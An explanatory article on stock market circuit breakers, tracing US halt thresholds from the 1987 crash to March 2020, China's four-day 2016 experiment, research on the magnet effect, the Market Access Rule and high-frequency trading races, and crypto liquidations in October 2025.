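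Low-priced stocks get less protection because the bands must be at least $3 from the reference price for a stock that closed at $1 or more, and at least $1 from it for a stock that closed lower. A $10 stock can therefore move by 30%, and a $2 stock has no floor because its lower band would be below zero. Leveraged funds get proportionally wider bands, so one that triples an index's daily moves can rise or fall 60%.

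At night, there is no automatic pause like the one the 15-second rule triggers in the daytime. A stock that reaches its band can keep trading inside it, and the listing exchange may halt the stock if orders priced outside the bands keep arriving. The halt then lasts for the rest of the session, because the reopening is meant to wait until more buyers and sellers are present. This arrangement is sensible in a thin market, but it requires people to decide in the middle of the night whether to halt a stock.

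The SEC received no comments on the proposal and approved it in August as a first step. The exchanges will report on the overnight bands every quarter and use the data to design a permanent version. The daytime bands also needed a similar trial, since it took three years to correct the reference price that caused most of their pauses.

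## Halts of the whole market

Price bands act on one stock at a time, so they do little on a day when nearly every stock is falling. The US therefore also has a market-wide circuit breaker, which stops trading in all listed shares and options on them once the S&P 500 has fallen far enough below its previous close. The first version dates from 1988, long before programs did most of the trading. A common objection is that the threshold pulls prices toward it. This is called the magnet effect, and it may also occur before single-stock pauses.

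### The rule

FINRA's *Guardrails for Market Volatility* sets out the three thresholds:

| Fall in the S&P 500 from the previous close | Before 3:25 p.m. | From 3:25 p.m. to the 4:00 close |
|---|---|---|
| 7% (Level 1) | 15-minute halt | No halt |
| 13% (Level 2) | 15-minute halt | No halt |
| 20% (Level 3) | Market closes for the day | Market closes for the day |

If the index closes at 6,000, the next day's thresholds are 5,580, 5,220 and 4,800. Levels 1 and 2 can each halt the market only once a day. If the index recovers after a Level 1 halt and then drops below 5,580 again, trading continues unless the index falls to 5,220. Rises in the index never trigger a halt.

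The 3:25 cutoff ensures that trading can resume before the market closes at 4:00. A halt that began at 3:24 would end at 3:39, leaving 21 minutes to reopen thousands of stocks and set closing prices. A halt that began at 3:50 would run past the close.

The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), which the exchanges and FINRA wrote with advisers from six large trading and investment firms, describes how the halts work. One of the data processors calculates the three levels each morning and compares the index with them every second from 9:30. When the index crosses a level, the processor sends a message, and the listing exchanges halt trading in each of their stocks. Fifteen minutes later, the exchanges begin reopening auctions.

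In March 2020 this procedure stopped more than 9,000 stocks and about 900,000 options series. But staff at the CME halted stock index futures by hand after they heard the announcement on a conference call, about a minute after each breach, and traders exchanged roughly 4,400 contracts in the meantime.

### From the 1987 crash to the present thresholds

On October 19, 1987, the Dow Jones Industrial Average fell 22.6%. By midday the next day, heavy selling had stopped trading in many stocks, and several options and futures exchanges had suspended trading without coordinating with one another. Rumors spread that some clearing houses were in trouble. The President's Working Group on Financial Markets (1998), made up of the Treasury, the Federal Reserve, the SEC and the CFTC, wrote that the market was close to shutting down.

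In January 1988, a presidential task force under Nicholas Brady, later Treasury Secretary, pointed out that the market had in effect halted itself, in the most damaging way. The Brady report recommended planned halts, coordinated across stocks, options and futures, in place of "the unavoidable circuit breakers of chaos and system failure".

The exchanges adopted the first rule that October. A fall of 250 points in the Dow stopped trading for an hour, and a fall of 400 points stopped it for two. Those were falls of about 12% and 19% at the time. Share prices then rose while the thresholds stayed the same, so by July 1996 a fall of only 4.5% would have halted the market. Regulators pressed the exchanges to update the thresholds, and in early 1997 the exchanges raised them to 350 and 550 points. They had already halved the length of the halts.

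The first halt came on October 27, 1997. At 2:36 p.m. the Dow was down 350 points, or 4.54%, a fall it had matched on 11 earlier days since 1945. Trading stopped for half an hour. By 3:30 the Dow was down 550 points, which triggered a one-hour halt and so closed the market for the day, 30 minutes early. The next day the Dow fell at first and then finished 4.7% higher.

The President's Working Group concluded that neither halt had been necessary. Firms had no unusual trouble with cash, credit or computer systems, and most traders waited for the first halt to end. Its staff also looked for a magnet effect. S&P 500 stocks fell by 0.01% a minute in the morning, 0.03% a minute in the hour and a half before the first halt, and 0.10% a minute between the reopening and the second. The staff saw no clear magnet effect before the first halt but some sign of one before the second, when investors knew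 they might not be able to trade again until the next day. They were cautious about this finding because the steepest one-minute falls were scattered through the period rather than clustered just before the threshold.

In April 1998 the exchanges switched to percentage thresholds of 10%, 20% and 30% of the Dow, which they converted to points every quarter. The 10% threshold didn't apply after 2:30 p.m.

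The Flash Crash did not trigger this rule. The Dow fell about 9%, just short of the first threshold, and even a 10% fall would not have halted trading, because the plunge came at about 2:45, after the cutoff.

The 2012 revision dealt with both problems by lowering the thresholds to 7%, 13% and 20% and moving the cutoff to 3:25. It also replaced the Dow's 30 stocks with the S&P 500, required the thresholds to be recalculated daily, and cut the first two halts to 15 minutes. A 9% fall in the S&P 500 at 2:45 would now halt trading. The SEC made the rule permanent in March 2022, through its order in *Self-Regulatory Organizations; New York Stock Exchange LLC; Notice of Filing* (2022). The exchanges must now analyze every market-wide halt and report to the SEC.

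The first threshold has gone from 12% to about 4.5%, then to 10%, and then to 7%. Each deliberate change responded mainly to the most recent failure. The 2021 working group more or less admits this, describing 7% as a compromise between a level that was too low in 1997 and one that was too high in 2010.

### The case for stopping and the case against

A halt gives investors more time to meet margin calls, which can't be done in seconds. Suppose an investor holds $100,000 of shares, $60,000 of it borrowed from a broker who requires the investor's own stake to be at least 35% of the value. If the shares fall 10%, the stake is $30,000 out of $90,000, or 33%, and the investor has to pay in $1,500. If the money doesn't arrive in time, the broker has to sell about $4,300 of shares to get back to 35%. That is almost three times the cash shortfall, and it adds to the selling in a market that is already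 falling. Subrahmanyam's review for the British government, *Stock market circuit breakers*, lists extra time for margin calls among the main arguments for halts.

The same review describes models by Greenwald and Stein and by Kodres and O'Brien in which investors who think a stock is cheap stay away when prices move wildly, because they can't tell what price they will get. A halt lets the exchange collect their orders and match them with the sellers' in one auction at one price. Firms can also use the time to check their price data, as many tried to do during the Flash Crash.

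In *Circuit breakers and market runs*, Bongaerts, De Luca and Van Achter (2024) compare a falling stock market to a bank run. Each investor sells because others might sell first, so the price can keep falling even if nobody initially wanted to sell. Trading halts are the standard tool against such runs, though Bongaerts and his colleagues consider them poorly understood.

The economist Eugene Fama made the classic argument against halting the whole market. If investors have good reasons to think that companies are worth less, a halt only delays the new price, and volatile prices aren't a sign of a fault when the news is volatile. Halts also stop people from trading when they need to. The President's Working Group warned that an early close on a day when many options expire could have caused firms severe losses because they couldn't have adjusted their hedges. A halt may also leave fewer orders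 waiting in the market afterwards. Subrahmanyam cites a study by Goldstein and Kavajecz that found this on the day after the 1997 halts, because traders were slow to resubmit their expired orders.

The arguments for a halt mostly apply when trading has broken down, and those against it when trading still works. The US rule halts trading based only on how far the index has fallen, which can be the same in either case.

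### How a threshold can attract the price

Avanidhar Subrahmanyam's *Circuit Breakers and Market Volatility* (1994) was the first formal treatment of the magnet effect. In its model, when traders fear a halt, they trade earlier than they otherwise would, which makes prices swing more.

An example shows the choice they face. A fund has to sell a block of shares by the end of the day. If it sells everything at once, it pushes the price down and loses $400,000. If it sells half now and half later, each half costs it only $100,000. But if a halt traps the second half, the fund expects to lose $1 million. With a probability q of a halt, the patient plan costs on average

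$100,000 + (1 − q) × $100,000 + q × $1,000,000 = $200,000 + q × $900,000.

The fund should sell everything now if this is more than $400,000, which happens when q passes about 22%. Its sale pushes the price closer to the threshold, which raises q for everyone else. Another fund that would have waited until q reached 30% may now sell too, even though none of the sellers has learned anything bad about the companies.

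Subrahmanyam also considered a large market and a small one that are linked and halt together. As traders move from the large market to the small one, price swings and liquidity decrease in the large market and increase in the small one. The large market could therefore be calmer partly because price swings have moved to the small one.

The magnet effect can also arise when no trader faces a deadline. Chen, Petukhov and Wang (2017), in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, model a single trading day in which optimists about a stock borrow from pessimists to buy more of it. Both groups can adjust their holdings at any moment unless the price falls to a threshold, which closes the stock market for the rest of the day.

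Without a threshold, the price is an average of what the two groups think the stock is worth, weighted by their wealth:

1/P = w/V₁ + (1 − w)/V₂

P is the price, V₁ and V₂ are the optimists' and pessimists' valuations, and w is the optimists' share of total wealth. If the optimists own 90% of the wealth and value the stock at $100, and the pessimists value it at $98, the price is $99.80.

The closure makes the pessimists set the price. An optimist with borrowed money normally sells some stock when the price drops, to keep the debt manageable. The optimist cannot sell during a closure, so a bad enough fall could make the debt impossible to repay. Optimists therefore have to sell enough stock to pay off all their debt before the market closes. The only buyers are the pessimists, who must be willing to put all their wealth into the stock, and they will do so only at $98. The price at the closure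 is therefore $98, however little of the wealth the pessimists own.

As the price approaches the threshold, optimistic investors cut their borrowing early because they know what a closure would do to the price. Their sales make part of the fall happen sooner. In one version of the model, with a 5% threshold and normal volatility of 3% a day, the price a quarter of the way through the day is up to 1.2% lower than it would be without the threshold. Late in the day the gap shrinks to 0.3%, because a closure then would be short and worries investors less.

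The effect on volatility is much larger. Near the threshold, bad news lowers the stock's value and also forces optimists to sell, so the price falls further than the news alone would justify. Early in the day, volatility at the threshold reaches 6%, almost double the level without a circuit breaker.

Higher volatility makes the halt more likely. By a rough calculation, a price that moves at random and starts half a percent above the threshold has about a 30% chance of touching it in the next ten minutes if daily volatility is 3%, and about a 60% chance if it is 6%. This slightly exaggerates the difference, because volatility in the model reaches 6% only at the threshold.

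The effect is stronger when there are fewer pessimists, because the market then has more borrowing to unwind. If the two groups in the example each owned half the wealth, the price before the closure would be $98.99, and it would have to drop by only $0.99 to reach the pessimists' valuation. When the optimists own 90%, it has to drop by $1.80.

These results depend on two assumptions. The first is that prices could fall almost without limit while the market is closed, so optimists can't keep any debt. Chen and colleagues also tried a version that limited the possible loss during the closure. The results were similar when optimists owned 30% or 60% of the wealth, but reversed at 90%, where the threshold raised prices and reduced volatility. The second is that the market works perfectly to begin with, with no mistaken orders, panics or missed margin calls for a halt to fix. The model can therefore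 measure the harm from a halt but not its main benefits.

*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024), the published version, adds a test on market data. According to Vereckey's MIT Sloan article, *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*, the researchers used E-mini trades from 2013 to 2020 to measure how far the market was from the nearest threshold at each moment. As the market neared a threshold, volatility and trading volume rose, and sharp falls became more likely than sharp rises. Volatility rose faster close to the threshold.

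This approach doesn't depend on actual halts, which are rare, because the market is always some distance from a threshold. But the distance shrinks only when share prices have already fallen a lot, and bad news makes markets volatile with or without a halt rule. The results fit the theory, but a market without thresholds might have behaved much the same on those days.

### China in January 2016

China came closest to a direct test of tight thresholds. After a turbulent 2015, its securities regulator introduced a market-wide circuit breaker based on the CSI 300, an index of 300 large companies. A 5% fall stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% fall closed the market for the day.

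The rule took effect on January 4, 2016, and the index reached both thresholds that same day. After the first halt ended, the index's loss grew from 5% to 7% in seven minutes. On January 7 it reached both thresholds again, and the whole trading session lasted half an hour. The regulator suspended the rule that evening, after four trading days.

China's thresholds were almost the same as the ones that had failed in New York in October 1997. The Dow's two halts that month came at falls of 4.5% and 7.2%, and the second closed the market early. American regulators had published their criticism of that design more than 17 years before China adopted its version.

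*Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China*, a study of the two days, found that the halts failed to stabilize the market, delayed price adjustment and added to volatility. *The magnet effect of circuit breakers and its interactions with price limits* (2020) looked at stocks that rose to their daily price ceiling during a market collapse. By one measure, the pull of the ceiling grew sixfold when the index was within 3% of a market-wide halt. Because these prices were rising, the result suggests that buyers also hurry when they may soon be unable to trade, as Subrahmanyam's theory implies, although the sample is tiny.

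Two days can't show how far Chinese shares would have fallen without the rule, and investors had unrelated reasons to sell. But the seven minutes are hard to explain by news alone. Anyone who wanted to sell that day knew that another 2% fall would end trading for the day, and if they all rushed to sell before then, their selling would trigger the close.

### Four halts in March 2020

The current US thresholds had their first real test when the COVID-19 pandemic reached Europe and America. All four halts were at Level 1.

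| Date | Halt began | Lowest point of the day | Close |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 9 | 9:34:13 a.m. | −8.0% | −7.6% |
| March 12 | 9:35:44 a.m. | −9.6% | −9.5% |
| March 16 | 9:30:01 a.m. | −12.2% | −12% |
| March 18 | 12:56:17 p.m. | −9.8% | −5.2% |

On the first three days, most of the fall had happened overnight. E-mini futures had dropped 5%, the most the CME then allowed outside regular hours, and stayed there, so traders could see that stocks would open lower but not by how much. On March 16 the index's loss reached 7% one second after the open, before most of its stocks had held their opening auctions.

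The 2021 working group judged that the halts had worked as intended. All S&P 500 stocks reopened within 15 minutes of the end of each halt. The opening and reopening auctions together handled about as many shares as opening auctions had in January, and quotes became steadier afterwards. After most of the reopenings, rising prices triggered more single-stock pauses than falling prices did.

The working group also rejected the idea that the 7% and 13% thresholds had a magnet effect, pulling the index down toward them. In 2016 a subcommittee advising the SEC had cited China in asking for the first threshold to return to 10%. The working group replied that the index had kept falling after each halt and then settled at levels unrelated to the thresholds. On March 11 it had fallen 6.1% and turned around without reaching 7%.

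This is a weak test of the 7% threshold. A magnet effect speeds up the fall before a halt, so the index's path afterwards is little evidence for or against one. On three of the four days, selling had hardly any time to speed up before the halt. The evidence on the 13% threshold is better, because on March 16 the index came within a percentage point of it without reaching it. But this is a single near miss, and a magnet effect would only make a halt more likely.

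March 18 is the most informative day, since the index fell gradually for more than two hours. In the minutes before the halt, the number of shares on offer at the best prices was close to its January level for most groups of stocks. That counts against a rush to sell, and also against the need for a halt, because the buyers hadn't left. Hui Chen told MIT Sloan that the data from that month showed no obvious signs of dysfunction and that the market would probably have been fine without the halts.

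With a 10% threshold and the same prices, only March 16 would have had a halt.

Academic findings on the four halts are similarly mixed. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* found higher volatility and wider spreads right after trading resumed, but also more trading and more buying of the stocks that had fallen furthest. The study tries to isolate the effect of the halts by comparing changes in one set of data with changes in another. This is difficult because a market-wide halt leaves no US stocks trading, so the comparison has to come from other times or other markets. According to Investment Executive, the World Federation of Exchanges found that returns became steadier and selling pressure eased after the halts, although spreads widened. The federation is the exchanges' trade group, and the working group's members were also mostly exchanges. Both reached the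 conclusion that suited them, so the federation's finding that spreads widened is more persuasive than its findings in favor of the halts.

The episode led to two sensible fixes. In October 2020 the CME widened the overnight limit on stock index futures from 5% to 7%, to match the stock market's first threshold. After a Level 1 or Level 2 halt, futures now resume trading five minutes before stocks, so that buyers in the reopening auctions have a recent price to go by.

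### Evidence from daily limits, experiments and simulations

Market-wide halts are so rare that even a worldwide count gives researchers few cases. Dong, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *The magnet effect of price limits*, found nine to study in six countries in March 2020, all during the same panic. The S&P 500 fell 7% below its previous close on only 16 days between 1962 and the 2021 report. Researchers have therefore turned to substitutes.

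One substitute is a daily price limit on each stock, which stocks in some markets hit often. In the period that researchers have studied most, most Chinese shares could not trade more than 10% above or below the previous day's close. Unlike a halt, a price limit lets trading continue at or within the limit. In *Statistical Properties and Pre-hit Dynamics of Price Limit Hits in the Chinese Stock Markets*, Wan, Xie and colleagues (2015) counted more than 62,000 daily hits of the upper limit and 44,000 of the lower one between 2000 and 2011. They found that prices slowed down near the limits, the opposite of a magnet effect, in which prices speed up as they approach a limit.

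A follow-up paper, *The cooling-off effect of price limits in the Chinese stock markets* (Wan, Wang and colleagues, 2018), examined the trades just before a stock hit its price limit. In rising markets, the average price drop per trade shrank from 0.084% at the 14th-last trade before the lower limit to 0.063% at the last. The paper also found cooling in the direction of trades: as the price approached a limit, the next trade became less likely to move towards it, especially at the lower limit.

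Some of this slowdown is mechanical, because no trade can go past the limit and the last steps towards it have to be small. The tests also use only days on which a stock hit its limit. They can show how the price moved on those days, but not whether the limit made such days more frequent, which is the magnet effect in Chen's model.

In the 2015 study, when a stock hit its lower limit, it opened lower still the next day 76% of the time. If the limits had mainly stopped overreactions, the price should usually have bounced back, so this looks more like the delay Fama described.

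The same paper cites studies of other markets, two of Taiwan and one of Korea, that did find a magnet effect. One of the Taiwanese studies found it clearly for rises but only weakly for falls. Results can also differ within one market. Subrahmanyam's review describes research on stock index futures in October 1989, when prices seemed to accelerate towards one limit and to steady before another less than two weeks later.

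Researchers can create as many halts as they want in laboratory experiments. In one by Ackert, Church and Jayaraman, also in that review, people traded faster as the price neared a halt. Such experiments isolate the motive well, but they can't show how large the effect is when traders have large sums and borrowed money at stake.

The oldest evidence comes from the Tel Aviv exchange, which improvised trading halts during the 1987 crash. *Stock Market Crashes and the Performance of Circuit Breakers* (Lauterbach and Ben-Zion, 1993) found that the halts reduced the next morning's imbalance between buyers and sellers and softened the first fall in prices, but did not change the level at which prices settled.

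A simulation can run the same crash with and without a rule. *Comparing effects of price limit and circuit breaker in stock exchanges* (Mizuta and Yagi, 2023) simulates a market with 1,000 traders and one stock worth 10,000. For a while, the program turned 15% of orders into mistaken sales. With no rule in place, the price fell by about 2,050 on average. Mizuta and Yagi then tested a price limit, which moved any order too far from a recent price back to the limit, and a halt, which triggered at the same distance.

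When the reference price was old enough, the halt and the price limit worked equally well. With one pair of settings, both held the fall to 315. When the reference price updated more quickly, the limit did worse, and the price fell by 1,296, compared with 869 under the halt. Sell orders piled up at the lower limit, which then moved down before they expired. This left unsold shares at each price on the way down, which blocked the recovery.

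In this simulation, the stock's true worth never changes, and the traders never see a halt coming. A halt looks good partly because the mistaken orders run out while trading is stopped. Mizuta and Yagi therefore restrict their conclusion to mistaken orders in single stocks. In Chen's model, anticipation of a halt causes all the trouble, and there are no mistaken orders, which are the reason for the halt here. Neither model can show how the effects of anticipation and mistaken orders would balance in a real market.

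### Setting the thresholds

The evidence is better on how to design a halt than on whether to have one. A threshold has to be large relative to the market's ordinary movements. If an index typically moves 1% in a day, a 5% threshold is five times the usual daily move, but if it typically moves 2.5%, the threshold is only twice the usual move. Chen argues that China, where prices normally swing more than in the US, needed wider thresholds than the US, not narrower ones.

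Regulators who set a threshold from past data are likely to set it too tight. In the 2017 model, prices are more likely to reach a given level if a halt is set there, and the difference grows as the threshold tightens. Data from before the rule would therefore understate how often the halt would trigger. A tight threshold also narrows the gap between the day's highest and lowest prices, which looks like success, but it makes prices within that gap more volatile.

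The distance to the next threshold and the length of the halt there also matter. In 1997 and in China, the second threshold was less than three percentage points beyond the first, and reaching it ended the day's trading. Both times, prices fell quickly from one to the other. Today's US thresholds are six and seven points apart, and the second halt lasts only 15 minutes, so traders have little reason to sell in a panic to avoid it. The record is thin, but it fits the idea that traders rush to avoid a long closure more than a halt as such.

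All these rules are public, so traders can plan around them. Keeping them secret would not help much, because people would guess them and the best guessers would profit. A different kind of trigger might help. *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* shows in a mathematical model that a halt triggered by volatility has weaker side effects than one triggered by a price level. Chen would like regulators to look for direct signs of disorder, such as a lack of buyers.

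Simple rules have drawbacks even when the halts they trigger are very short. *Breaking news* (Winkelmann and Yao, 2026) studied automatic halts in E-mini futures that began just after economic data releases. Prices tended to overshoot the level that the news justified. The halts interrupted trading just when traders needed to work out what the new data meant for prices.

Leaving the decision to officials also has drawbacks, though. On March 16, 2020, the market halted one second after it opened, and no committee could have weighed the signs of disorder in that time. Officials would also face pressure from people losing money, and traders would start betting on what the officials would do. A fixed rule with distant thresholds and short halts avoids most of these problems and gives sellers little reason to rush to trade before a halt. The 20% threshold is an exception because it closes the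 market for the rest of the day. The 2021 working group declined to say whether this threshold has a magnet effect, because the index had never come near it under the current rule.

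## How common limits change the pressure to automate

Limits on trading programs also change the competition between the firms that use those programs. Before the SEC adopted the Market Access Rule in 2010, some brokers had refused to offer unchecked, or "naked," market access because of the risk. By one estimate that the SEC cited, such access accounted for 38% of daily US share volume. The SEC wrote that without a rule, these brokers could be "compelled by competitive and economic pressures" to offer it anyway.

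This was a forecast, and the SEC named no broker that had given in to the pressure. But the reasoning is sound, and it helps explain why nearly everyone who commented on the rule supported its goal, including many brokers who would have to pay to comply.

### Two brokers and one check

Suppose two brokers compete for the same fast-trading customers, and each chooses whether to check orders. The table shows illustrative yearly profits for each broker, in millions of dollars, after subtracting the expected cost of accidents.

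| | Broker B checks | Broker B skips |
|---|---|---|
| **Broker A checks** | A earns 10, B earns 10 | A earns 4, B earns 11 |
| **Broker A skips** | A earns 11, B earns 4 | A earns 7, B earns 7 |

If B checks, A earns 11 by skipping and 10 by checking. If B skips, A earns 7 by skipping and 4 by checking. A earns more by skipping whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both skip and earn 7 each, although each would have earned 10 if both had checked. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. It can happen even if both brokers understand the danger, and a promise to keep checking wouldn't hold, because each would gain by breaking it.

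A rule that binds both brokers stops either from skipping the controls, so each earns 10. Even if complying cost each of them an extra 2, they would still be better off than without the rule. But if the rule binds only A, then A earns 4 and B earns 11, which is the worst result for A.

In practice, a rule works through penalties. A 10% chance of a fine of 20 for skipping the checks is an expected penalty of 2. If the other broker checks, skipping then earns 9, which is less than the 10 from checking. But if the other broker skips, skipping still earns 5, which is more than the 4 from checking. Each broker will therefore do what it expects the other to do. Checking is better whatever the other broker does only if the expected penalty is above 3. Weak enforcement can therefore be enough in an industry where most firms already comply, but fail where few do.

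The model leaves out reputation and long relationships with customers, which may explain why some brokers were still holding out in 2010. It also leaves out the harm a runaway program does to other investors in the same stocks. Because of that harm, a rule could be worth having even if both brokers preferred to skip the checks.

### Why being first pays

Naked access attracted customers because it avoided the delay of a broker's checks. WatersTechnology's *Aite* article reported research that put the delay on a typical connection through a broker's systems at 4 to 8 milliseconds. That delay hardly matters to a pension fund, but for some trading firms it determines whether a strategy makes any money.

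*The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (Budish, Cramton and Shim, 2013) explains why a market maker can lose money to rivals that are no faster than it is. Suppose a market maker offers 10,000 shares of an S&P 500 fund at $100.00. The price of E-mini futures then jumps in Chicago, so the fund is now worth $100.05. The market maker and nine equally fast rivals see the jump at the same moment. The market maker tries to cancel its offer, while the rivals try to buy at the old price. The exchange processes messages one at a time, so only the first to arrive counts. On average, the market maker's message arrives first one time in ten. The other nine times, a rival buys the shares at the old price and the market maker loses $500.

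Everyone in this example has the same information. The fastest trader still profits because the exchange has to process one order first, and winning by a microsecond pays as much as winning by a second. Market makers recover their losses by charging a wider spread, which ordinary investors pay. They also offer fewer shares, because a larger offer loses more when its price goes out of date.

Each firm has a reason to spend on speed, but if they all spend the same amount, none gets ahead, which makes this another prisoner's dilemma. In 2010 Spread Networks finished a cable, estimated to cost $300 million, that cut the round trip between New York and Chicago from 16 milliseconds to 13. Microwave links soon cut it to 8.5.

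Budish and his colleagues measured the race to trade on price gaps between E-minis and SPY, the largest S&P 500 fund. The median duration of these gaps fell from 97 milliseconds in 2005 to 7 in 2011, but the median profit hardly changed, at about 0.08 index points, or $4 per E-mini contract. About a thousand such opportunities occurred each day, worth around $75 million a year in total. Competition had made the opportunities shorter but not less profitable, so traders still had a reason to get faster.

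Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"*, measured these races across a whole stock exchange. They obtained every message between traders and the London Stock Exchange over nine weeks in 2015. These messages include the failed attempts, which ordinary market data omit because an order that arrives too late doesn't change the order book.

The average stock in the FTSE 100, an index of the largest British companies, had 537 races a day, or about one a minute. These races made up 22% of trading volume. The winner most often beat the next firm by 5 to 10 microseconds. The average race was worth about £2, and the winner lost money in about a fifth of them. Six firms won 82% of the races.

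Outside the races, traders paid about 0.53 basis points (hundredths of a percent) of the value traded to cover market makers' losses to faster firms. The average cost of trading was just over 3 basis points, so ending the races could cut it by about 17%. Aquilina and his colleagues estimate that firms win about $5 billion a year from races in stock markets worldwide. That figure is much less certain than the number of races, because it is extrapolated from nine weeks of trading on one exchange. Budish had also argued for years for a reform that would end the races.

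At these speeds, a customer whose orders were delayed an extra 50 microseconds by a check would lose most of the typical races. A broker that kept the check while others dropped it would soon lose its fastest customers, as the SEC feared.

### What happened when everyone had to check

The Market Access Rule let researchers see what happens when all brokers have to add a check at about the same time. Most of the rule applied from July 2011, but the requirement to check customers' orders against credit and capital limits began on November 30. *Unfiltered market access and liquidity* (Chakrabarty, Jain and colleagues, 2021) uses that date as a natural experiment, a change that researchers didn't arrange but can study like a trial.

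"Unfiltered Market Access and Liquidity" tracked 120 US stocks, split equally among large, medium and small companies, from October 2011 through January 2012. It estimated how trading changed after November 30, allowing for each stock's price and volatility and for a trend over time. The table gives the main results from its Internet Appendix, with percentage changes calculated from the estimates there.

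| Measure | Change after November 30, 2011 |
|---|---|
| Share of trades that hit a new quote after about 200 microseconds | Down 2.1 percentage points |
| Share of trades that took more than 900 microseconds to do so | Up 2.5 percentage points |
| Number of quotes | Down 24% |
| Number of trades | Down 15% |
| Price impact after 15 seconds | Down about 16% |
| Effective spread | Down about 6% |
| Realized spread | No significant change |

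The effective spread is what a trader pays relative to the midpoint between the bid and the ask. It averaged about $6.71 on a $10,000 trade. Of this, $4.39 was price impact, the amount by which the market moved in the next 15 seconds against the firm that had posted the quote. That firm kept the other $2.32, called the realized spread. After the checks began, the cost of the trade fell by about 40 cents.

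Chakrabarty and her colleagues conclude that the checks delayed orders and drove some speed-dependent strategies out of the market. This gave firms that post quotes more time to update them. The share of quotes that they changed or cancelled within three milliseconds of a trade on another exchange rose by about one percentage point. Fewer of their quotes went out of date, so they lost less to faster traders. Competition made them pass the whole saving on to the traders on the other side, so the realized spread stayed the same.

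An equal delay for everyone wouldn't change who arrives first, so the checks must have slowed the buyers and sellers trying to hit quotes more than the firms that posted those quotes. The most likely reason is that cancelling an order uses no credit, so cancellations don't need to wait for a credit check.

The SEC had accepted that the rule would probably raise latency and trading costs and reduce liquidity, but argued that the added safety justified this. On this evidence, latency did rise, but trading costs did not, and liquidity improved, at least for a typical trade.

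The study tests several other explanations. Price impact did not drop significantly around November 30, 2012, so the result is probably not a year-end pattern. Nor did it drop in July 2011, when the rest of the rule took effect. The study also compares the 80 medium and small US stocks with Canadian stocks of similar size that didn't trade in the US. The number of trades fell for the US stocks but hardly changed for the Canadian ones.

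But Canadian spreads also narrowed, by about a third as much as American ones on a cruder measure. Calmer markets everywhere therefore probably caused some of the raw improvement in the US. The main estimates adjust for volatility, but this is hard to do perfectly when a rule covers every US stock from the same day, leaving none for comparison. The Canadian test can't solve this problem for large companies, because Canada had too few of them to match with American ones.

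The data don't identify which firms had used naked access, so the claim that some strategies left the market is inferred from the lower activity and slower reactions. Four months is also too short to tell whether the improvement lasted once brokers had made their checks faster. The study measures the cost of ordinary trades, not the number of accidents that the checks prevented, and Knight Capital had its accident eight months after the checks began.

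Still, the study is good evidence against the common objection that slowing the fastest firms must make the market worse for everyone else.

### Faster checks and smaller firms

The rule requires a check but doesn't specify how long it must take, so brokers could still compete by checking faster, and they had already begun to. The research that WatersTechnology reported compared the slow connections with a service that still ran the broker's checks but placed the equipment next to the exchange's.

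The wider race for speed also continued. According to Aquilina and colleagues, firms commonly measured speed in milliseconds around 2011 and in microseconds or even nanoseconds by 2021. Firms moved trading programs from software into specialized hardware, which can also run a credit check.

This is better than a race to remove checks, but it still gives brokers a reason to weaken them. Comparing an order with one fixed limit is faster than estimating the chance that each of a customer's open orders will trade. A broker that uses the simpler check, or sets its limit so high that it rarely blocks anything, can attract customers from a more careful rival. Because each firm sets its own thresholds, the two brokers' dilemma can return in a milder form. FINRA's examiners keep finding loose limits, as one would expect from this competition, though carelessness could also explain them.

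In *Checking the Unchecked*, Craig (2016) gives a more favorable account, describing early uncertainty about the rule followed by a more resilient system. Craig worked for Fidessa, which sold trading software, so this is a supplier's view.

The rule was also harder on small firms. Based on the SEC's averages, technology and compliance would cost a broker about $82,000 a year. That is 8% of revenue for a firm that takes in $1 million a year, but less than 0.1% for one that takes in $100 million. A small broker might need a simpler system than the average firm's, or could rent one. The SEC estimated that a supplier would charge about $4,000 a month for each exchange, or $96,000 a year for two.

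Small brokers also lost a way to compete. Several commenters told the SEC that they couldn't afford the fast exchange connections that large firms had, and that naked access narrowed the gap. The SEC replied that the ban applied to large brokers too. It conceded that the rule might lead small firms to merge and so reduce competition, but thought the protection was worth it.

On the day the credit checks took effect, Adam Afshar, who ran the trading firm Hyde Park Global Investments, warned of "a two-tier market" in which brokers traded fast and customers traded slowly. Markets Media reported the remark from a conference in New York. Broker-dealers must check their own orders too. But a firm that controls its own checks can build them into its trading program, while a customer has to accept whatever delay its broker imposes. The rule probably favored large broker-dealers over small customers,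 even as investors' average trading costs fell.

### Crypto markets on October 10, 2025

A common rule protects careful firms only from rivals that have to follow it. In the example of the two brokers, a third broker outside the regulator's authority could skip the checks and take customers from both. Crypto exchanges are one example of competition without common limits.

Most crypto trading is in perpetual futures, contracts that track a coin's price and never expire. They allow high leverage, meaning a trader can hold a position much larger than their collateral. According to *Autodeleveraging* (Chitra, 2025), some exchanges offer leverage of up to 125 times, compared with about 10 to 15 times for stock index futures at the CME. A 10% fall in price wipes out the collateral at 10 times leverage, but a 0.8% fall is enough at 125 times.

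These exchanges do have automatic limits, but each one designs its own, mainly to stay solvent. Suppose a trader puts down $1,000 to hold $10,000 of bitcoin. If the price falls 9%, the exchange liquidates the position, selling the bitcoin without asking the trader. If it sells at that price, $100 of the collateral remains. But if buyers are scarce and it can sell only at 12% below the original price, the loss is $1,200, which is $200 more than the collateral, and someone has to cover the difference.

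An insurance fund pays first. When it runs out, the exchange uses auto-deleveraging, which closes the positions of profitable traders on the other side. Most exchanges rank these traders by profit multiplied by leverage and start with the highest.

On October 10, 2025, a threat of 100% US tariffs on China sent crypto prices down sharply. FTI Consulting's *The Crypto Crash of October 2025* (2025) reports that exchanges liquidated more than $19 billion of positions in about a day. The amount of bitcoin on offer at the best prices fell by more than 90% on major exchanges, and many market makers withdrew or quoted very wide spreads. SKrypto's *Gone in 60 Seconds* reports that at least 1.6 million accounts lost positions and that the main cause is still in dispute.

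According to CryptoSlate's *Weekend 'Crypto Black Friday' liquidation cascade*, more than half of the liquidations took place on one exchange, Hyperliquid. Chitra found that Hyperliquid also used auto-deleveraging more than 40 times in about ten minutes and closed $2.1 billion of positions. Chitra estimates that it took $45 million to $52 million more from winning traders than it needed to cover the shortfall. *Risk-Based Auto-Deleveraging* (2026) shows that many accounts were partly or fully closed within five minutes during the same episode.

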